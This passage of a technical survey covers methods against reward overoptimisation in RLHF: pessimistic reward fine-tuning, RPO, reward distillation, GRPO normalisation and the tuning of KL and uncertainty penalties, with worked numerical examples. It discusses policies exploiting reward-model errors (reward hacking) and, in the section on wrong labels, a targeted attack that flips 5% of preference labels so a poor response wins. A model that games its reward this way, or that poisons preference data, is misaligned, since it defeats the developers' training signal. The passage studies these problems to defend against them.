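share of comparisons that i won − share that r predicts = (πᵢ − π_ref,ᵢ) / λ.

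A small dataset for the three-response example has 99 comparisons of A with B, of which A wins 73%, as Bradley-Terry predicts, and one comparison of A with C, which C wins by chance. Because C won its only comparison, the logistic loss alone would raise its score as far as the reward model allows. With λ = 10, the adversary can lower C's score without limit once the policy produces C more than 15% of the time. This threshold is C's reference share of 5% plus 10 times the 1% of comparisons that C won. At equilibrium, where neither side can improve, the policy produces A 90% of the time and C 10%, for a true value of 0.80. A and C then have equal scores, and B's is 0.78 lower. The true gap between A and B is 1, so the game has also shrunk a gap that could be estimated correctly from the data.

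The reference comparison is necessary because the logistic loss depends only on differences between scores. Without E_ref[r], the adversary could subtract 1,000 from every score at no cost, and the objective would have no minimum. The comparison also provides a safety guarantee similar to FREEHAND's. If the policy equals the reference policy, the first two terms cancel and the game's value is λ times the lowest possible loss. The equilibrium policy does at least as well in the game, and the true reward r* is one of the adversary's options, so

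true value of the policy ≥ true value of the reference − λ · [L(r*) − lowest loss].

The bracket measures how much better the best-fitting reward function explains the labels than the true one does. In the example it is 0.021, so the policy's value can't be more than 0.21 below the reference policy's 0.45.

### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, turn this game into an extra stage between reward modelling and policy training. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats four steps:

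1. Draw n responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned language model, and keep the one with the highest current score.
2. Draw one response to the same prompt from the reference policy.
3. Compute the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and add λ times the logistic loss on a batch of labelled pairs.
4. Update the reward model to reduce this total.

PPO then trains a policy on the frozen result, with no KL penalty.

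The method uses best-of-n sampling as the policy because it needs no training. For any reward function, the best best-of-n policy selects responses using that function's own scores, so the maximising policy is known without a search. The update in step 4 can treat the selected response as fixed, since small changes in the selection have no first-order effect on the maximum.

This arrangement avoids a common instability, which would arise if each side of the 100-comparison game fully re-optimised in turn. If the policy always produced C, the reward model would push C's score down to its lower limit. The policy would switch to A, the reward model would raise C's score to its upper limit because of C's single win, and the policy would return to C. The cycle would never settle at 10%. PET instead takes small steps down a single function of the reward model, at one hundredth of its PPO learning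 rate. However, it needs many samples. With n = 64, a batch of 128 prompts requires 8,192 candidate responses.

#### Results with and without the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the summaries against human-written ones. With best-of-n sampling, the win rate under the ordinary reward model rose from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128. Under PET it stayed between 36.6% and 39.2%. PET's reward was better, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 as n grew, and the ordinary reward model showed no overoptimisation in this range.

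The PPO results test the claim that KL regularisation becomes unnecessary. Where PPO had a KL penalty, β was 0.05.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but not the one trained on PET's reward. This is strong evidence that PET removes some errors PPO would otherwise exploit, but much weaker evidence that PET is better than a KL penalty, because the ordinary pipeline with β = 0.05 came within 0.6 points of PET. Over two random seeds, the averages were 41.4 ± 0.6 for PET without the penalty and 40.5 ± 0.3 for the ordinary pipeline. Head to head, PET's policy beat the ordinary one 57.2% of the time but only tied with DPO, at 50.1%.

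On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 and DPO scored 95.0. PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, so its second run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

The comparison also omits intermediate penalties. PET shrinks reward gaps, so a penalty coefficient of 0.05 restrains the policy more under PET than under the ordinary reward. A coefficient of 0.01 or 0.005 might beat both settings in the second row. Results from several points in training would also help, because a policy that looks good after one pass may still get worse later.

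#### Where the theory stops short

PET's theorem bounds how much worse the final policy can be than any best-of-n policy that the data cover, and the bound shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons. The theorem does not cover PPO. By the conventional formula, best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that supplies the samples, while the PPO policy reached 114. PET's adversarial training included no text from so far away, so its success with PPO is an empirical finding that may not carry over to other tasks.

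The bound is also about as loose as the earlier one for linear rewards. With the same reward range and 100,000 comparisons, it is about 21 at 95% confidence, even if we set the coverage coefficient to 1 and ignore the size of the reward class.

A subtler problem arises in the small example because the equilibrium gives A and C equal scores. A policy trained on those frozen scores with no KL penalty could settle anywhere between always choosing A, with a true value of 1, and always choosing C, with a true value of −1. PET's proof assumes that the final reward function is the worst one for the policy trained on it, but minimising over reward functions does not ensure this when the best responses tie. Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie by splitting probability between A and C in the reference policy's proportions, which gives C 9%. Xu, Kang and colleagues point out that a KL term loosens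 their bound, but the term also makes the best policy unique, which their argument requires.

Two papers support the claim that distance from the reference policy is a crude measure of uncertainty. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) treats penalties on distance as a trivial special case of penalties on uncertainty. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports several KL-regularised runs in which the learned reward and the true reward moved in opposite directions. A KL penalty can therefore be too weak for some policies and too strong for others. Neither finding implies that the best KL coefficient is zero once the reward is pessimistic.

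### How the adversary becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty, and this lets them eliminate the adversary altogether. They prove that, under mild conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed reward function, the best policy π_r then has the exact formula given at the start, and the policy's side of the game is worth β log Z(x). The same formula, solved for the reward, gives

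r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The game subtracts the average reward of some baseline responses, which can come from the reference policy or be the preferred responses in the data. When the expression above replaces that reward, the two log Z terms cancel. Only −β · E_base[log π_r] remains, plus a constant. The logistic loss on r becomes the DPO loss on the policy, so the whole game reduces to

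minimise over π: λ · (DPO loss) − β · E_base[log π(y | x)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses. Many developers already add such a term to DPO to keep training stable. In the derivation, this term replaces the adversary and has a relative weight of β/λ. Liu, Lu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

DPO needs the extra supervised term because its loss depends only on the responses in each pair. With a single comparison in which A beats B, any policy that never produces B minimises the loss, including one that produces C half the time. Changing β does not help because it only rescales each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the gradient's direction.

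On the 100-comparison dataset, plain DPO trained to convergence puts all its probability on C because of one lucky win. With β = 0.5, λ = 10 and the reference policy's responses as the baseline, RPO gives A 77%, B 13% and C 10%, for a true value of 0.68. Using the preferred responses as the baseline instead lowers C's share to 6%, because C appears only once among them.

RPO needs about as much compute as DPO, since it requires no sampling and no second network. In the RPO paper's tests on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, it beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, another automated comparison of chat models. But in PET's experiments, RPO won 34.0% of summary comparisons, against 38.8% for DPO. Those runs used the official RPO code without its default chat template, because the template had made RPO's results worse. RPO's reward exists only as a ratio of policy probabilities, so developers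 cannot inspect it separately or use it to run PPO on fresh responses.

#### Good responses that look bad

Pessimism protects against a bad response that wins comparisons by luck. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes the opposite problem, in which a good response is rare in the data and loses by chance, so training moves a good initial model away from it. In the paper's example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts from the best available policy. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO, DPO with a supervised loss, and several related methods, including the chi-squared method, all produce a policy more than 0.1 worse than the initial one. This can happen with any number of comparisons, because the good response may still appear in only one of them.

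The supervised term in that example imitates preferred responses, which never include an unlucky good response. Imitating the initial model's own responses would be safer, because the guarantee from the comparison with the reference policy would then limit how much worse the trained policy can be than the initial model. However, the same term would also preserve the initial model's bad behaviour.

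Rashidinejad and Tian propose a different remedy in two parts. The first, POWER, uses a worst-case reward and replaces the divergence from the initial model with a weighted entropy term. This lets the policy learn from well-covered responses that the initial model rarely produces. The second, dynamic labels, gradually changes each preference label during training so that untrustworthy pairs lose their influence. Across several settings, the two together improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

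Dynamic labels combine robustness to unreliable individual labels with robustness to reward error in a single training run. But the theory behind them assumes uncorrupted labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it treats pairs as unreliable only when they have too few comparisons. A consistent mistake across hundreds of pairs would not count as unreliable by this criterion.

### Distilling rewards into the policy

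Direct methods such as RPO give up the separate reward model, and with it most of the tools for correcting labels. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, put it back without reinforcement learning. They train an explicit reward model, score pairs of responses once in advance, and fit the policy by minimising

[r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − β log(π(y₁)π_ref(y₂) / (π(y₂)π_ref(y₁)))]².

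Distillation gives each pair a finite target. If the reward model scores A one point above B and β = 0.5, the policy should multiply A's odds over B by e², or about 7.4. DPO has no finite target when every pair has a single label. Fisch and colleagues show that its optimal policies then include some that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. Distillation also works on unlabelled pairs, so developers can include kinds of responses that annotators never compared.

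Distillation can use any robust loss from the reward-model stage, so it is a convenient way to combine the two kinds of robustness. But with diverse enough pairs, the distilled policy is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum for r̂. If r̂ is the mean of the four scores in the three-response example, the distilled policy gives C a probability of 64%, as PPO would.

A pessimistic version of distillation replaces the single reward model with a family and maximises the worst-case improvement across it. Fisch and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to adding another KL term to the distillation loss. Distillation performed about as well as existing direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. As with an ensemble, at least one reward model in the family must be free of the bias. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*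 (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies distributionally robust weighting to a similar regression to guard against shifts in the data.

#### Penalties applied after training

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses the simplest uncertainty set, an interval around each response's reward. The adversary chooses the lowest reward in every interval, so the robust policy is the DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β), where κ is half the width of that response's interval, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Developers can apply this correction to a finished model.

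Each interval's width is computed from a graph whose nodes are responses and whose links are weighted by the number of comparisons between them. In the three-response example, with 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, C's interval is about 1.7 times as wide as A's. Only the difference in width lowers C relative to A, so A's interval would have to be ±2.2, even though A is well studied, to bring a C that scores 2.5 down to A's level.

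Language-model data rarely form a useful graph. A typical prompt has two responses and one comparison, so both responses have equal widths and the correction leaves their ratio unchanged. The other possible responses have no links, but the theorem requires a connected graph. In a grid world, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and reduced constraint violations by 73%. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the graph with a score for how ambiguous the model's preference was. Accuracy stayed at 58%, and the only change was a slightly larger gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses, which is not evidence of caution.

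Gupta, Fisch, Dann and Agarwal address the same problem in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025). Their solution also starts from a minimax problem, according to Dann, Mansour and Mohri in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026).

### Updating the reward model on the policy's own responses

All the methods so far lower scores where old data provide little support. Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. This can correct scores that are too high or too low, but only if the update uses new evidence about quality.

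Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the original one, then multiply the pair's loss by both ratios. For the policy that puts 64% on C, a comparison of A with C gets a weight of 8.2 and a comparison of A with B gets 0.055. The method adds no caution, and the weights have no effect if the reward model can already fit every pair exactly. With long responses, multiplying many token ratios can also give a few pairs almost all the weight.

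*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model after every policy step. A reward model normally takes only the text as input. R2M also gives its scoring head the policy's internal features for that text, and relies on them more as training goes on. For each prompt, it treats the responses with the highest and lowest current scores as a preferred and rejected pair, and trains the scoring head on them with the logistic loss. Late in training, the responses to a prompt become so similar that their scores are almost the same, so R2M adds an entropy term to spread the scores out.

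These updates contain new information about the policy but none about human preferences. If C scores 4 and A scores 1, R2M labels C as the winner and trains the head to widen the gap. PET would sample the same C and lower its score. R2M can therefore reinforce an error that a pessimistic method would correct, unless the policy's features distinguish C as bad. Huang, Xia and colleagues find that deep features separate preferred from rejected responses. They also report higher win rates than RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The gains were 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.3 points on Reddit summaries, with little extra computation.

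New human labels are the only reliable way to learn that C is bad. Dann and colleagues describe the loop of collecting them as a game in its own right. The reward model fits all the labels so far, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and people compare those responses with others, adding new labels to the dataset. The overoptimised policy is useful because it produces the most informative examples. Among 100 pairs drawn from the policy that puts 64% on C, about 41 compare A with C. The reference policy would need about 820 pairs to produce that many.

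Dann and colleagues tested their framework on simulated control tasks, where the learned model predicts physics, and left language models to future work. One of their results about stability is still relevant. On a hopping robot, they gave extra weight to data from regions where the model was wrong. The error in the difficult regions was 0.077 ± 0.006 with weights capped at 3 and 0.119 ± 0.016 with a cap of 10, so aggressive correction was worse on average and less predictable. Their convergence proof covers the average of all rounds, not the last model, and assumes a convex problem, which training a neural reward model is not.

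### Wrong labels in the data-fit term

L(r) is the only term that stops the adversary from lowering a response's score, so labels that wrongly favour a response also keep the adversary from lowering its score. The targeted attack described earlier changes 5% of 10,000 labels so that C appears to beat A. With λ = 10, the equilibrium policy still produces A 81% of the time and C 19%, which gives a true value of 0.62. With λ = 100, the policy always produces C. In PET's theorem, λ grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a developer who used λ = 10 for 100 comparisons would use λ = 100 for this dataset.

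The safety guarantee fails in the same way. After the attack, the best-fitting reward function has an average loss 0.065 lower than the true one. The policy can therefore fall below the reference policy by up to 0.65 with λ = 10 and by up to 6.5 with λ = 100. As before, more data would not remove this bias.

Reversed labels can harm RPO in a second way. If its baseline consists of the preferred responses, each reversed label also trains the policy to imitate the worse response. Using the reference policy's responses as the baseline avoids this. Importance weighting can add to the harm because it gives each comparison of A with C 148 times the weight of a comparison of A with B, and the attacker reversed half of the comparisons involving C.

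Replacing the logistic loss in L(r) with a robust one works less well than it might seem, because the game needs a loss that keeps growing as the adversary contradicts the data. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, and the loss with flips inside the likelihood never exceeds 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%. These bounds make the losses tolerate wrong labels, but they also limit the penalty for contradicting correct ones. Once the loss is near its bound, the adversary can keep lowering a score with almost no further penalty. Suppose the labels are clean, λ = 10, the policy always produces A, and B and C have equal scores. If score gaps can reach four points, the adversary's best move under the sigmoid loss is to put A four points below the others, even though A wins most of its comparisons.

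The unbiased flip correction fails for a different reason. Its loss on a single label has no lower bound, so whenever the policy's most likely response has lost a comparison, the adversary can widen that margin and improve both terms of its objective. The losses for label smoothing and sparse offsets keep growing with the size of a contradiction and don't have this flaw, but the distortions described earlier remain.

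A safer combination would deal with wrong labels before the game begins. Developers could first train a reward model with a robust loss and use it to predict the probability that each labelled pair's first response is better. These probabilities would then replace the original labels in an ordinary logistic loss inside the game. As long as they stay strictly between 0 and 1, that loss grows when the reward gap between the two responses becomes very large in either direction, so it always restrains the adversary. The robust loss would already have removed much of the influence of isolated wrong labels. None of these papers tests such a combination, and it would not help against the attack on C.

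## Setting the strength of caution at each stage

Correcting a reward model for flipped labels changes the scale of its scores, and most of the safeguards in policy training depend on that scale. A KL coefficient or uncertainty penalty that worked well before the correction may be too weak or too strong after it. Developers can derive part of the adjustment algebraically but have to measure the rest.

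### How reward scale affects β and the penalty

The KL-regularised optimum depends on rewards only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the earlier pair with 20% of labels flipped, the logistic loss gave a reward gap of 0.99 instead of 2. Correcting the loss roughly doubles that gap, which is like halving β.

A variance penalty adds a second effect. Take μ − σ²/(2β), the approximate form of the entropic reward. Doubling the scores doubles μ but quadruples σ². In general,

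cμ − c²σ²/(2β) = c(μ − cσ²/(2β)).

The c outside the bracket acts like a smaller β, so setting c = 2 makes the policy respond twice as strongly to reward differences. It also doubles the penalty's weight relative to the mean, because c appears inside the bracket too. For an overrated response such as C, these two effects oppose each other.

The settings behave differently because β and δ are in reward points, whereas the λ in UWO is in inverse reward points.

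| Setting | Change that keeps the policy the same when rewards are multiplied by c |
|---|---|
| β | Multiply by c |
| Budget δ for a set of reward functions | Multiply by c |
| α in a budget of α · KL | Multiply by c |
| λ in μ − λσ² | Divide by c |
| Penalty σ²/(2β), using the policy's own β | None beyond the change to β |
| Lowest score, or mean minus standard deviation | None beyond the change to β |

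The fifth row gives a practical reason to tie the penalty to β, as Hahami and colleagues do. They also suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance. If so, a λ copied from another project reflects that project's reward scale and calibration errors.

Real corrections reduce precision as well as changing the scale. On the same pair, the flip correction doubled the gap but tripled its standard error. If ensemble members learned from separate samples of labels, their variance would grow about tenfold, and the variance penalty would be about five times as large relative to the gap. Of that increase, a factor of 2.4 comes from the loss of precision and a factor of 2 from the change of scale.

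### What GRPO's normalisation removes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling all the scores has no effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that only the division changes what training optimises. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025), the reward term for very large groups becomes the expected reward divided by its standard deviation under the previous policy. Measured in reward points, the KL coefficient is therefore β times that standard deviation.

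Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's own penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. In the three-response example, with that penalty, the ensemble's mean scores and β = 0.5, GRPO without the division gives C a probability of 75%. Halving every score, as label noise might, lowers this to 51%. With the division, C gets 81% whether or not the scores are halved.

With GRPO, a change of reward scale therefore does not alter the relative strength of β, but it does alter that of a variance penalty. The penalty changes the relative spacing of the scores, and normalisation preserves that spacing. After correcting the labels, developers might see no reason to adjust β and overlook that the penalty's relative weight has doubled.

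With groups of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. Lowering C's score from 2.5 to 1.1 therefore has no effect in a group with A, which scores 1, because C still scores higher. Larger groups preserve more of the spacing between rewards but add their own distortion. In one calculation in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), normalisation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and the shift did not change steadily with group size. Trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the predictions. A penalty tuned for one group size may therefore need retuning for another.

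Normalisation also amplifies small differences in reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that the policy's drift is roughly p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardised ones, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Standardising therefore multiplies the drift by 4 at p = 0.5 and by about 100 at p = 0.99. This may be useful when a checker gives the reward, but small differences from a learned reward model can be mostly noise.

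*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths problems with exact rewards, the division made little difference.

Removing the division by the standard deviation also changes the balance between reward and KL. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle trajectories, notes that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO's division at least doubles them. A β chosen with the division in place is too strong once it is removed. *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed constant instead, which restores the balance without giving extra weight to groups with similar scores.

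#### Where to put each penalty

Uncertainty penalties should be subtracted before normalisation, when they share the reward's units. Suppose a group contains one copy each of A, B and C, and λ = 0.5. Subtracting the penalty before normalisation gives C an advantage of −1.20, while subtracting it afterwards gives −2.08. If all the scores double, C's advantage becomes −1.39 with the penalty subtracted before normalisation and −12.2 with it subtracted afterwards, because the penalty quadruples while the standardised reward stays the same. Wang and colleagues also add their regret bonus before normalisation.

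This arrangement does not account for uncertainty when the reward model is equally unsure about every response to an unfamiliar prompt. The penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Developers would have to give the whole prompt less weight after normalisation.

It is less clear whether the KL penalty should be part of the reward. If it is, dividing by the standard deviation rescales it too. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this changes the penalty's weight by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. The paper treats this as a fault because its target objective gives KL the same weight on every prompt. But the reward is rescaled by the same factor, so within a prompt the balance between reward and penalty is still the one β specifies in reward points. If the KL term is kept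 outside the reward, its weight is constant, but β is then measured in standard deviations of the reward.

### Losses that preserve only the ranking

A symmetric loss does not determine the size of the reward gaps. Nishimori and colleagues list the logistic, squared and exponential losses among those that can recover preference probabilities, and hence rewards, while the hinge loss and all symmetric losses cannot.

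This makes an ensemble penalty hard to interpret. Suppose two models trained with the sigmoid loss both score response B at 0, but one scores response A at 2 and the other scores it at 10 because it trained for longer. Both models prefer A, but A's mean score is 6 and its variance is 16, so UWO with λ = 0.5 gives A a reward of −2 and ranks it below B.

Regret-robust policies might seem a better match, because Wang and colleagues' theorem requires only a correct ranking, which symmetric losses can preserve. This is an inference from two results that neither paper tests together. Wang and colleagues also trained their main proxy with a Bradley-Terry loss.

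The budget is the weak point of this pairing. Scores of 1, 0.99 and −1 rank A, B and C correctly, and so do scores of 10, 0 and −10. With δ = 2, the regret policy splits its probability almost equally between A and B under the first set of scores, for a true value of 0.50, and always chooses A under the second, for a true value of 1. The second policy is better here only because the ranking is right. If the model had wrongly given the 10 to C, the same budget would have provided no protection.

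Developers could multiply all the trained scores by one number, fitted with the logistic loss on a small set of trusted labels. That would give δ a usable scale, but it could not fix uneven spacing between scores, such as 1, 0.99 and −1. If the policy stage needs a calibrated penalty, a likelihood that includes the flip rate is probably safer.

### Charging twice for the same doubt

Separate safeguards can each respond to the same weakness in the data. Suppose A's true reward is 2 points higher than C's and 20% of labels are flipped. With β = 0.5, optimising the true rewards would multiply A's odds over C by 55. The table adds one cautious choice at a time. Its ensemble penalty lowers A's reward by 0.2 points relative to C's, a value chosen for illustration.

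| Choice | Gap | β | Factor applied to A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2 | 0.5 | 55 |
| Logistic loss on flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Label smoothing added | 0.56 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Ensemble penalty added | 0.36 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| β doubled | 0.36 | 1 | 1.4 |

Each choice may look reasonable given that the labels are noisy, but together they have the same effect as training on the true rewards with β = 5.6.

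Two earlier results fit this pattern. Adding a KL penalty to PET's pessimistic reward lowered the win rate, and Coste and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted ensemble needed a much smaller KL coefficient than a single reward model did. Neither experiment varied label smoothing, ensemble penalties and KL together, so how much the three overlap is unknown.

The safeguards only partly overlap. A KL penalty grows when the policy produces text that is rare under the reference model, even if the reward models agree on its score. An ensemble penalty grows with disagreement between the reward models, which can be large even when the policy has hardly moved from the reference. A sensible rule is to correct for label noise in the reward model first, then set the policy's penalty to cover only the remaining error.

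### Fixed, shared and KL-dependent budgets

In the three-response example, the average reward error on the policy's responses grows quickly as β falls, whereas a fixed budget implies that it stays about the same throughout training. The last column gives a budget of 0.18 + 1.48 · KL, fitted to the first and last rows.

| Policy trained on the mean score | KL divergence | Average error | KL-dependent budget |
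|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| β = 4 | 0.015 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.40 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A fixed budget measured on the reference policy would cover only 8% of the final error, while a fixed budget large enough for the last row would be about 13 times larger than needed at the start. The KL-dependent budget does much better, but it still falls almost 30% short at β = 1 because error doesn't necessarily grow linearly with KL.

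Wang and colleagues found KL-dependent budgets more stable than fixed ones, but the budgets they compared also differed in size. They report fixed budgets of 10, 20 and 40 and values of α from 0.5 to 10, of which they chose 10. If the budget uses sequence-level KL, as their formula implies, then at α = 10 it passes 40 once KL exceeds 4 and is about 325 at the peak gold reward, where KL is 32.5. A fixed budget of several hundred would have been a useful control. The chosen α was also the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

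Their pilot estimate of the starting budget adds up the absolute differences between proxy and gold scores for each prompt. This requires the two scores to have the same scale and zero, not just to agree about which response is better. A proxy that scores responses A, B and C each one point too high would appear to have a total error of 3, although it would produce the right policy. Subtracting the average difference for each prompt avoids this particular mistake.

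A pilot can also miss rare responses. With 16 samples per prompt, there is a 44% chance that C never appears, in which case the measured error is zero. Repeating the measurement on responses from a partly trained policy would detect C more reliably.

Sharing one budget between the stages avoids tuning a second one, but the same number can mean quite different things at each stage. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the shared ρ applies to comparisons in reward modelling and to prompts in policy optimisation, and a value that ruined the reward model barely affected the policy's scores. Separate values would be easier to justify. Tying Hahami and colleagues' adversary to the policy's β at least keeps the units consistent.

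β itself can follow a schedule. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), dividing β by i in the i-th iteration worked better than keeping it fixed. Moving the reference to the latest policy after each iteration, with β unchanged, worked better still. If every iteration reached its optimum, the two methods would give the same policy, because each move of the reference multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). The paper attributes the difference to the moving reference, which keeps the policy near responses that the reward model had scored well in the previous iteration. The final value of β therefore doesn't fully describe how cautious a run was.

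### A tuning order with a worked case

No source tests a complete procedure for tuning both stages. The order below follows from the dependencies above, because each step uses units that earlier steps establish.

1. **Estimate label noise.** Give annotators control pairs in which one answer is plainly better, and count the mistakes. If they get 20% of 200 pairs wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 26%. That is too wide for the flip correction, which is very sensitive to the assumed rate. About 1,500 control pairs narrow the interval to 18–22% and the fitted gap to 1.79–2.29. Annotators may slip less often on easy pairs, so the estimate could be low, which is the safer direction.
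2. **Fit and calibrate the reward model.** Compare its predicted probabilities with held-out labels, allowing for flips in those labels too. At a 20% flip rate, a correct prediction of 88% should match only about 73% of them. Rescaling the scores to fit the raw labels would bring the compression back. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording annotators' confidence, because ordinary labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike.
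3. **Fix the reward scale.** *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) scores a large sample of responses from the starting policy before GRPO begins and keeps the resulting normalisation for the whole run. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a similar order in DPO. It fits a scale for each prompt, limited to between ½ and 2, and freezes it before training the policy, because one pair per prompt makes fitting both at once difficult. An ensemble needs one divisor for all its members. Wang and colleagues instead normalised each member with its own running statistics and used λ = 1, so the strength of their UWO penalty could change during training.
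4. **Set β with the uncertainty penalty switched off.** Short runs at several values show how far the policy moves and when the trusted score starts to fall. Another option is an adaptive controller, which *ClaHF* (2026) uses in text classification to keep KL near a target. The controller makes up for a change in reward scale by changing β, but a fixed λ still needs its own conversion.
5. **Add the policy penalty from measured error.** Score some of the policy's own responses with a trusted evaluator in the same units, and choose λ so that the penalty matches the average overestimate at each level of disagreement.
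6. **Re-tune β and the penalty together.** The β from step 4 had to control errors that the penalty now covers, so it is probably too large.

Suppose label noise has halved every score in the three-response example. This is a simplification, because real noise shrinks large gaps more than small ones. The developers chose β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 using the halved scores, and now correct the reward model.

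| Stage | β | λ | C's share | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved scores | 0.5 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.41 |
| Corrected scores, old settings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 32% | 0.29 |
| Corrected scores, converted settings | 1 | 0.05 | 19% | 0.41 |
| Step 4: β alone | 4 | 0 | 8% | 0.46 |
| Step 5: penalty from measured error | 4 | 0.52 | 3% | 0.53 |
| Step 6: both re-tuned | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 0.89 |

Correcting the scores without changing the settings makes the policy worse. The correction doubles the penalty's relative weight, but it also doubles the rewards relative to β, and C gains more from the larger rewards than it loses from the heavier penalty. Doubling β and halving λ restores the old policy exactly.

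In step 5, the evaluator finds that C's mean score is 3.5 points too high. The ensemble's variance for C is 6.75, so λ is 3.5/6.75, or 0.52. At β = 4 this λ helps only a little, because the strong KL penalty also keeps the policy from moving towards A. Most of the gain comes from lowering β afterwards. In this example β could go even lower, since the models score A and B perfectly. In a real pipeline, β also has to be high enough to limit the effect of errors that every model shares.

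The measurement in step 5 also determines whether any penalty is appropriate. If C deserved a 4, the evaluator would find that C's mean score was 1.5 points too low, and λ should be zero.

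## Testing whether the combination beats either half

A pipeline with two robust stages can beat the standard pipeline even if one of them contributes nothing. Measuring each stage's contribution requires four policies: one with neither change, one with only the robust reward model, one with only the robust policy objective, and one with both. All four should start from the same model and use the same preference data, prompts and evaluator.

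### The four cells and the interaction

Let G be a policy's gain in gold reward over the starting model. The interaction is the gain from both changes together minus the sum of their separate gains, which simplifies to

interaction = G(both) − G(reward model only) − G(policy only) + G(neither).

The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented gold gains | Standard policy objective | Robust policy objective |
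|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Robust reward model | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The robust reward model adds 0.20 alone, the robust objective adds 0.30 alone, and together they add 0.35. The interaction, which is the combined gain minus the sum of the separate gains, is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, so the benefits of the two changes partly overlap. The combination is still the best of the four, by 0.05. If it had scored 1.25, it would have beaten the standard pipeline but been worse than the robust objective alone. Developers deciding what to deploy should therefore compare the combination with the better of the two changes alone.

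One published experiment fills such a grid, if the KL penalty counts as the policy-stage safeguard. The summarisation win rates for PET, the pessimistic reward fine-tuning described earlier, give an interaction of 36.0 − 40.8 − 40.2 + 7.2 = −37.8 points. Either safeguard alone prevented the collapse, and using both gave a slightly lower win rate than using either one. But both penalised runs used the same β, and tuning β separately for each would probably have made the interaction less negative.

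The sign may also depend on how good the reward model already is. Wang and colleagues tested each of their policy objectives with three proxy reward models, which differed in size and in training on gold labels. None of the three used a robust loss. The advantage of their regret method was clearest with the middle proxy and shrank with the best one. A robust objective could therefore become more useful as a reward model improves from poor to fair, then redundant as it becomes excellent.

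### How many runs the grid needs

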